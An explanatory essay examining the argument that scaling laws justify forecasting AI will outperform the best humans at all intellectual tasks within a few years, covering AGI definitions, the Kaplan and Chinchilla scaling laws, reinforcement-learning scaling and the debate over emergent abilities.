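# Scaling laws and the forecast that AI will outperform the best humans at all intellectual tasks within a few years

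## The claim and the argument behind it

Many AI researchers expect AI systems to outperform the best humans at all intellectual tasks within a few years. Much of their confidence comes from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experimental results, that describe how an AI model's errors shrink as developers make it larger and train it on more data with more computing power. Some of these researchers also argue that scientists should already be choosing their projects and careers with this forecast in mind.

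Jascha Sohl-Dickstein makes both claims in his talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025). He is a research scientist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and machine-learning researchers know him mostly for originating diffusion models, the method that many image generators use. He gave the talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines on 15 August 2025, a few days after giving it at Harvard. In April 2026 he gave a talk with the same title (Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in a workshop on science after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities).

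The talk's title plays on a book of advice by the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. "Anthropocene" is a proposed name for the geological epoch in which humans reshape the planet, and the talk suggests that the epoch may be very short because humans may soon stop being the main intellects driving global change. A conversation with a graduate student prompted the talk. The student told Sohl-Dickstein that AGI was about three years off, but later described a plan to finish a PhD, do a postdoc and then see what faculty jobs were available. Sohl-Dickstein complains that the student believed the forecast over beers but ignored it when planning a life, which is a fair criticism whether or not the forecast is right.

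### Models, training and straight lines

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct word more likely. The model's loss is its average remaining error on text outside the training set. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding correct answers to maths and programming problems, to produce the kind of system that people talk to and give work to. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

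Researchers can't tell from a low loss whether a model can do a particular job, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score every model in the same way. One that Sohl-Dickstein showed, GPQA-Diamond, consists of hard science questions written by people with PhDs in the relevant fields. Models scored at about chance on it in 2023, and about two and a half years later they were beating PhD students in the students' own fields.

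A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years. On a graph with a linear scale tall enough to show the tenth year, the first eight years would all lie in the bottom sixteenth, and nobody could tell whether growth in those years was steady.

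On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If a quantity follows y = a·bᵗ, then log y = log a + t·log b, which is a straight line with slope log b. This makes steady exponential growth easy to check by eye and extend with a ruler. But extending the line can mislead, because growth that will eventually level off in an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) looks just as straight in its early part.

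### The argument in six steps

Spelled out, the case runs as follows.

1. A model's loss falls predictably as its size, its training data and its compute grow.
2. These inputs have grown exponentially for years and will keep growing.
3. Measured abilities rise along with them.
4. No obstacle is in sight that would stop this short of human level.
5. So AI will overtake the best humans at intellectual work within a few years.
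6. So researchers should change their plans now.

The talk offers little argument for the scaling law itself. Its graphs show training compute, benchmark scores and the length of tasks that models can complete. The law appears mainly in a remark that the leading labs will keep scaling up because they have not yet seen scaling stop working.

Past loss, compute and benchmark scores are measurements. The words "predictably" and "will keep growing" already go beyond what has been measured. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and point to cases where simple versions break down. The growth of inputs depends on money, chips and electricity, and scaling curves don't predict how much of these will be available.

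The MIT audience challenged the inference from benchmark scores to ability in general. One listener asked whether models might do well on tests that fail to track anything people care about. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that this was hard to rule out and that his answer rested partly on "vibes". He argued more convincingly that anyone who insists models lack an ability no test can capture bears a heavy burden of proof, because whenever someone has quantified a thing that models cannot do, models have soon learned to do it. This record is good evidence about abilities that people can write tests for, but weaker evidence about the rest, because benchmark designers naturally pick tasks whose answers they can mark.

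Still, his record on this point looks good. In August 2025 he thought it quite likely that models would solve open problems in theoretical mathematics within about six months. By November 2026, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture. That is far more than a listener in 2025 would have needed to see to be convinced. But VentureBeat also notes that human researchers still choose what to prove and supply the initial strategies, which are intellectual tasks too.

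"No obstacle in sight" is testimony rather than a measurement or, strictly, an inference. Sohl-Dickstein argues that it deserves weight by comparing AI with biotechnology, his wife's field. When specialists there are shown a falling line of cancer rates and asked whether it will reach zero, they start listing reasons why that will be much harder than the line suggests. People at the frontier AI labs have no such list for their own trend lines. That is some evidence the trends will continue, since specialists usually know best where a trend will break. But those people chose to work at companies that bet on the trend, and many researchers who expected it to fail presumably went elsewhere.

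Another listener raised the possibility that the growth curve is a sigmoid. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the exponential must bend, if only because the region of space that anything can reach grows with the cube of time. He said the important question is whether it bends before or after human level. He thinks resource limits are very far away, because energy use would have to grow roughly 10,000-fold before energy became a limit. Genewein and colleagues also accept that the curve is a sigmoid, but they are less sure where it bends. For the automation of AI research in particular, they say the point at which friction sets in is unknown.

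Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisited a March 2025 article that predicted four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: training on text, training by trial and error, letting models reason for longer before they answer, and software that turns them into agents. All four were still working in October 2026. The prediction has therefore held for a year and a half, which is a fairly long time in this field but well short of the period the forecast covers.

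A rising curve supports a forecast of "within a few years" only with an estimate of where the best humans fall on its vertical axis. As one reference point, Sohl-Dickstein calculates that a brain performs about 10²⁷ operations in a lifetime if every synapse performs one operation per millisecond. That is only slightly more than the largest training run at the time of his talk. He says that matching this number is not sufficient for intelligence and probably not necessary, but that it makes human-level behaviour somewhat more plausible. His forecast of "2 to 5-ish years" comes less from any graph than from the consensus around him in San Francisco, where, he says, people with "really long" timelines expect it to take a decade. Counted from the talk, his range is August 2027 to August 2030.

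The last step is a practical judgement. It requires less certainty about AI than the other steps, because a fair chance that AI could do a two-year project in days by the time it ends is reason enough to avoid the project. But it also requires assumptions about institutions, because a career depends on them as well as on machines. Sohl-Dickstein is much more confident about what AI will be able to do than about how people will use it, and he allows that there may be tenured professors for centuries.

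### What the forecasts are forecasts of

People use the term AGI to mean very different things. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions, including the Turing test and OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and proposes a series of levels instead of a single threshold. A general system is "Competent" if it matches at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" at the 99th. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. The top level, artificial superintelligence, is a system that outperforms everyone.

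Morris and colleagues think that "Competent" best fits what most people have meant by AGI. In the terms of their paper, which the speaker co-wrote, the claim that AI will beat the best humans at all intellectual tasks is a forecast of superintelligence. But the speaker mostly says "AGI" in the talk, and a listener who takes that to mean "about as good as a typical professional" will hear a much milder prediction.

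The meaning of "superintelligence" is no more settled. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They would place a machine that only matches the experts in every field between AGI and superintelligence. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the word for AI that does approximately everything better than "you".

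The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower terms. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Such a system could still be very bad at other work, such as contract law. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, or "virtually all cognitive tasks" in the group's earlier *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026). This is the nearest match to Sohl-Dickstein's claim, with "virtually all" in place of "all". The difference matters because a forecast about all tasks is wrong if AI fails to outperform the best humans at even one.

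Lifland and colleagues expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and expects it to lead quickly to TED-AI because AI systems doing research would build better AI. Quoting a date for SAR as the date for AI that beats everyone at everything leaves out this further inference from SAR to TED-AI.

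Economic impact is also a separate matter. Morris and colleagues argue for defining AGI by what a system could do, because law, ethics or custom may keep a capable system out of use. Investors, however, care about whether it is used. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, has announced that AGI has arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that economists would look for confirmation in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push those rates up. According to the headline, the market "doesn't care". This suggests that investors don't expect an imminent explosion of growth, but it is much weaker evidence about what the models can do.

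### The flying machine

When someone at MIT asked what AGI was supposed to be, Sohl-Dickstein answered with a slide comparing it to flying machines. Suppose people predict a machine that can fly. One year a machine glides for 100 metres and crashes, and the next year another glides for 180 metres. Later machines stay up for almost a minute, then for five minutes without steering, then for nearly an hour under control. People could have argued at length about which of these was the first to fly, but today the argument looks silly. He expects people to quibble in the same way about when AI becomes AGI, and soon afterwards he expects the answer to any question of the form "can a machine do this intellectual task?" to be obviously yes.

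This is probably right as a prediction about hindsight, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide beforehand. A shipping line in 1905 needed to know when scheduled commercial passenger flights would cross the Atlantic, not whether the Wright brothers' machine counted as flying. Those flights began in 1939. If the quibbling over AGI lasts even five years, someone could start and finish a doctorate in that time.

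People have begun to quibble over whether AGI has arrived. Huang announced that it had on 8 September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Even a fixed benchmark leaves room for argument. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

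A forecast that doesn't define its terms can't be judged right or wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes this complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich grades his own predictions, and he marked two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition.

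The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, takes the opposite approach. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050.

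The panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's forecasts for TED-AI are about two decades apart. The panel's definition is stricter about cost and about covering every occupation, but laxer about the human to beat, who is a 90th-percentile professional instead of a top expert. Those differences probably don't explain two decades. Most of the gap must be a real disagreement about the pace of progress, some of it perhaps due to evidence that came out between May and November. We can tell this only because both groups defined what they were forecasting instead of simply writing "AGI".

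Sohl-Dickstein's advice in the talk may not require a definition of AGI, though. A student choosing a thesis topic wants to know when AI will be able to do that kind of thesis, which could be years before or after it can do everything else.

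## How prediction error falls as models are scaled up

Researchers compute a trained model's loss by running it on text it wasn't trained on. For each token (a word or part of a word), they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token based on the preceding text. The loss is the average of these values, measured in nats. A model with a loss of 3 nats typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%, and one with a loss of 2 nats gives it about 14%. Loss can't reach zero because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

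### Measuring a scaling law

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to predict the result beforehand. Researchers therefore train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, plot their final losses and fit a curve. If the loss follows a power law, L = (k/x)^α, where x is the model size or the amount of text and k is a constant, then log L = α·log k − α·log x. This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the exponent α gives its steepness. Researchers can then extend the line to predict the loss of a larger model before anyone trains it.

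Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted three power laws:

- With ample data, loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^−0.076.
- With a large enough model, loss falls with the number of training tokens D as D^−0.095.
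- With compute C divided as well as possible between the two, loss falls as C^−0.050.

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. At a fixed parameter count, varying the ratio of the model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

These exponents are very small. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the very wide range over which it holds, which lets developers predict an expensive model's loss from cheap models.

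In 2026, an open research project called Marin ran an unusually clean test of such predictions with Delphi, a set of models it trained for the purpose. According to the model notes in Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team used models trained with 300 times less compute to register a forecast of the loss for its largest run, of 10²³ FLOP. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss. That is impressive, though GPT-4's training run used about 200 times more compute than Delphi's largest.

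Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend lines had to flatten eventually, because language is partly unpredictable. They also noticed that two of their scaling laws would eventually contradict each other. Their recipe for allocating compute added training data so slowly that, at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point, at a loss of about 1.7 nats, but warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. Developers have since gone well past 10²⁴ FLOP, and it turned out that the recipe needed changing.

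### Dividing compute between model size and data

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. On a fixed budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Model size grows faster even though the exponent relating loss to data is larger than the one relating loss to model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that larger models also learn more from each token, and so need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers largely followed the advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's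 Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

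The best split follows from a little calculus. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and, to stay within budget, uses 1% less data. The size term falls by about α% of its value and the data term rises by about β% of its value. The split is best when these two changes cancel, that is, when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

When α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are near one half, so size and data should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as Gopher but had fewer parameters (70 billion) and more training data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, which was more than 7 percentage points above Gopher's score.

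The advice was right, but some of the published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original figures and refitted the formula.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
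| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fit had two faults. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program also averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped too early and produced error bars so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed this mistake. It did little practical damage because they had estimated the best split in two other ways, both of which gave about 20 tokens per parameter, and had built Chinchilla accordingly.

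With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss is about 0.182 nats above the floor E, and 0.132 of that comes from too little data. Chinchilla's is about 0.157 nats above the floor, split almost evenly between limited model size and limited data. The two models' total losses differ by little more than 1%, but their exam results differed noticeably.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' error about the split to the small size of most of the earlier models and to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of each adjustment to the parameters shrinks during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. When they reproduced the original set-up, they found that, on one dataset, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.84.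 (The original exponent was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.) Counting the operations in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up period at the start of training, which was far too long for small models, then lowered it to 0.60. Correcting the learning-rate schedule made little difference. Tuning the batch size and other settings separately for each model size brought the exponent to 0.50, even without the corrected schedule.

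Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a tiny one. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate small models and counted parameters as Kaplan had, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

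This episode should make anyone who extends trend lines uneasy. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the misleading law, it fitted their data from small models almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998 or better (1 is a perfect fit). It was still a poor guide to large models, and the industry used a great deal of compute following it.

The corrected recipe minimises the cost of training, but a developer with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer because it will be cheaper to run. The recipe also assumes that no training text is repeated. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends it to cases where developers run short of text and have to reuse it.

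### Why power laws appear

Nobody has a complete explanation, but there are two main ideas.

One explanation is geometric. Suppose texts vary along d independent features, and a model with N parameters can learn the right prediction at about N points in that space and must interpolate between them. The gaps between points shrink as N^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to the gap, the exponent is 1/d, which is small when d is large. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that their exponents might have this meaning, very roughly. An exponent of 0.076 would correspond to about 13 features, and halving the gaps in 13 dimensions takes 2¹³, or about 8,000, times as many points. But the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, which applies to loss above the floor, would correspond to only about three features. It is hard to believe that language varies in only three ways, so the simple version can't be quite right.

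The other idea is that models first learn the knowledge that is needed most often. Suppose that predicting text depends on a great many separate facts and skills, and that the k-th most common is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). Word frequencies roughly follow a law of this kind. A model that has learned the n most common facts and skills will still make errors on the rest, whose total frequency is proportional to n^−α. If this is right, a model could learn each skill quite suddenly while its overall loss falls smoothly.

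Repeated attempts at a set of problems can produce a power law in a similar way. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the average failure rate over a set that includes a few extremely hard problems can fall as a power law, because the hardest problems account for most of the remaining failures.

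*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that two-layer models reading only 100 tokens at a time reproduce many of the earlier scaling results, which makes it unlikely that the laws depend on anything special about very large networks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists the conditions under which scaling laws break down as an open question, and notes that the experiments are too expensive for most academics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions can give different slopes. No theory yet predicts where the trend will end, so the case for extrapolating it rests on how well it has held so far.

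### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

That record comes mostly from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* as saying that companies mainly scaled up pre-training from 2020 to 2023, and that reinforcement learning, the further training that rewards correct answers, became a new focus in 2024. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so developers can also improve results by using more compute when the model answers.

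Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to look for a scaling law in this kind of training. They set aside 1,000 maths problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular points in training, and plotted the share of correct answers against compute. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

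R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The formula builds in a flattening that pre-training curves barely show.

The ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model passed a smaller model's final score using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. So when one of these curves flattens, the developer may only need a better method or a bigger model to improve further. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better with a small amount of compute end up worse with a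 large amount.

In their biggest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted the results over the next 50,000. That is an extrapolation by a factor of two, compared with a factor of 300 for Delphi. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. Both fit the data extremely well, with an average R² above 0.99, because the plateau appears only late in training, beyond the budgets of most researchers. But they disagree about how far away the ceiling is, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Predictions for up to twice the compute were very reliable in maths but more erratic in coding and planning.

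Graphs of answer-time compute usually plot accuracy on a benchmark against the number of tokens the model writes, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds that multiplying the tokens by 100 commonly raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. The points lie near a straight line, presumably the middle of another S-curve, though for some models and benchmarks the curve flattens below 80%.

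In November 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, drew mainly on charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. In those charts the line for reinforcement learning is only half as steep, so the same improvement from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the training compute. One reason may be that a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

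Companies could afford large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they were spending so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, multiplying it by ten adds only about 9% to the total bill. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. xAI seemed to have reached equal spending with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord estimated, with much guesswork, that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more reinforcement learning. He concluded that reinforcement learning would stop providing cheap gains after perhaps another jump or two.

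Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data behind the slope are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly, so long answers that are expensive now will become cheaper. It accepts that longer answers are often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve sometimes. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of answer-time compute would have solved before.

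The reply seems right about the slope, since Khatri and colleagues showed how much the curve depends on the method, and Ord took his from a single company's charts. Ord's point about the starting base is harder to answer, because nobody can repeat a millionfold increase that began near zero. Todd judged that training by trial and error was still working in October 2026, but that doesn't settle the matter, because Ord had allowed for some further gains.

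### Steep costs or dependable returns

Ord made a broader complaint in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), calling scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 means that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the compute it needs grows anything like that fast. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, so one would expect to notice an improvement. Better algorithms cut the compute needed by a constant factor each year, but Ord thinks they don't improve the exponent.

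The figures are correct, but they depend on measuring loss from zero, which no model can reach. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that adding a string of random characters to every text would raise the loss by a constant that no model can remove, although the models would be no worse at anything. The loss above this unavoidable floor would then be the more meaningful measure. Pearce and Song give an exponent of 0.178 for this excess loss, which means that ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute, whereas halving total loss under Kaplan's law takes a million times. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also finds that leaving out the floor makes the exponents look much smaller than they are. A floor should also make a loss curve bend away from a straight line, as Ord noticed Hoffmann's does, though he took the bend as a sign of even worse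 scaling.

This makes the returns look much better, though they still diminish. It also depends on an estimate of the floor, which rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit. A smaller excess is worth paying for only if it brings new abilities, which the loss curve alone can't show.

The small exponent looks more encouraging when progress is measured over time. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law implies that the excess falls by a steady percentage each year. At the fourfold yearly growth of the past decade, an exponent of 0.178 means that the excess shrinks by about 22% a year and halves in a little under three years. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, a lab that spends ten times more and gets the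 small improvement it expected is not seeing diminishing returns.

Ord accepts that progress has been impressive and that a modest technical improvement may be worth a great deal of money, especially if AI could one day replace much of human labour. The disagreement is mostly about how long anyone can keep multiplying the inputs. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that the compute in a scaling law is best understood as the amount of calculation required, whatever the hardware. Its cost depends on chips, algorithms and systems, which must keep becoming more efficient for the next increase in compute to stay affordable. If compute only doubled over the next ten years, the same exponent of 0.178 would mean that the excess prediction error fell by about 12%.

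## From lower prediction error to measured abilities

A developer can use a scaling law to predict that its next model will have a loss of 1.9 nats, but nobody can work out from that number whether the model will be able to audit a company's accounts. The forecast that AI will outperform the best humans is about tasks, so a forecaster has to know how the average prediction error over all text relates to the chance of answering one kind of question correctly, and then how correct answers on test questions relate to work that people want done.

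Loss is an average over all tokens, so it is only loosely linked to any one skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on being able to do long division. A model that raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 99% has learned long division, but its overall loss has fallen by less than 0.0005 nats. Similarly, Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on exam questions, although its predicted loss was only slightly lower.

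Some sceptics of scaling base their argument on this gap. They argue that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, but users care about new abilities, and no law determines which abilities will appear with the next tenfold increase in compute, or whether any will. Larger models have gained new abilities so far, but perhaps only because their training data covered more kinds of task. If models can't do much beyond what is in their data, progress should end once the data stop covering new kinds of task.

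The sceptics are right that scaling laws describe prediction error rather than abilities. Whether abilities are unpredictable in practice is an empirical question that researchers have debated since 2022.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did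 far better.

The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the problem, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, beat chance after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Extending GPT-3's flat trend would therefore have given the wrong forecast, and the developers' suspected explanation for the trend was also wrong.

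Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring contributed to the sudden jumps. On six of the tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved steadily in small models whose scores were still close to chance. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued more generally, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that for a given task and family of models, the sudden jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric. In addition problems, as Quanta Magazine describes the work, larger models got more of the digits right, and the improvement looked sudden only when an answer earned no credit unless every digit was correct.

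If a task needs 20 correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On a test of 100 tasks, each counted as correct only if all 20 of its steps are right, a model that improves from 70% to 80% accuracy per step has made real progress, but its score would probably rise only from zero to about one. A smaller improvement, from 95% to 99%, adds 46 points. If the test gave partial credit for correct steps, a researcher could have seen the improvement coming all along.

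The table is only approximate, because real steps are not independent and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake. The jumps still matter, because all-or-nothing scoring is right for many tasks. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. On such tasks, a model can go from useless to useful over a small range of per-step accuracy.

The explanation also does not cover every case. Wei and colleagues had pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model only picks a label and no partial credit is possible. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only once pre-training loss falls below a threshold, even when measured with smoother metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also concludes that continuous metrics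 smooth out some jumps but not others.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the famous examples, especially arithmetic. But whichever side of the dispute is right, a score near zero is poor evidence that models are far from being able to do a task, because they may already get each step right 80% of the time or be just short of a threshold.

### Predicting scores in advance

Some of the best predictions come from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and looked for a formula that gives a benchmark score directly from training compute. They settled on

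−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero.

The 20-step example leads to the same formula. If a model's loss averages ℓ nats per step, it gets all n steps right with probability Q = e^(−nℓ), so −ln Q = nℓ. If ℓ falls as a power of compute, so does −ln Q. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, Q then follows an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for a long time, climbs steeply, and slowly approaches 100%. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data.

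They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The usual method first predicts a loss from compute and then a score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues argue that this method does worse because the errors of the two stages compound.

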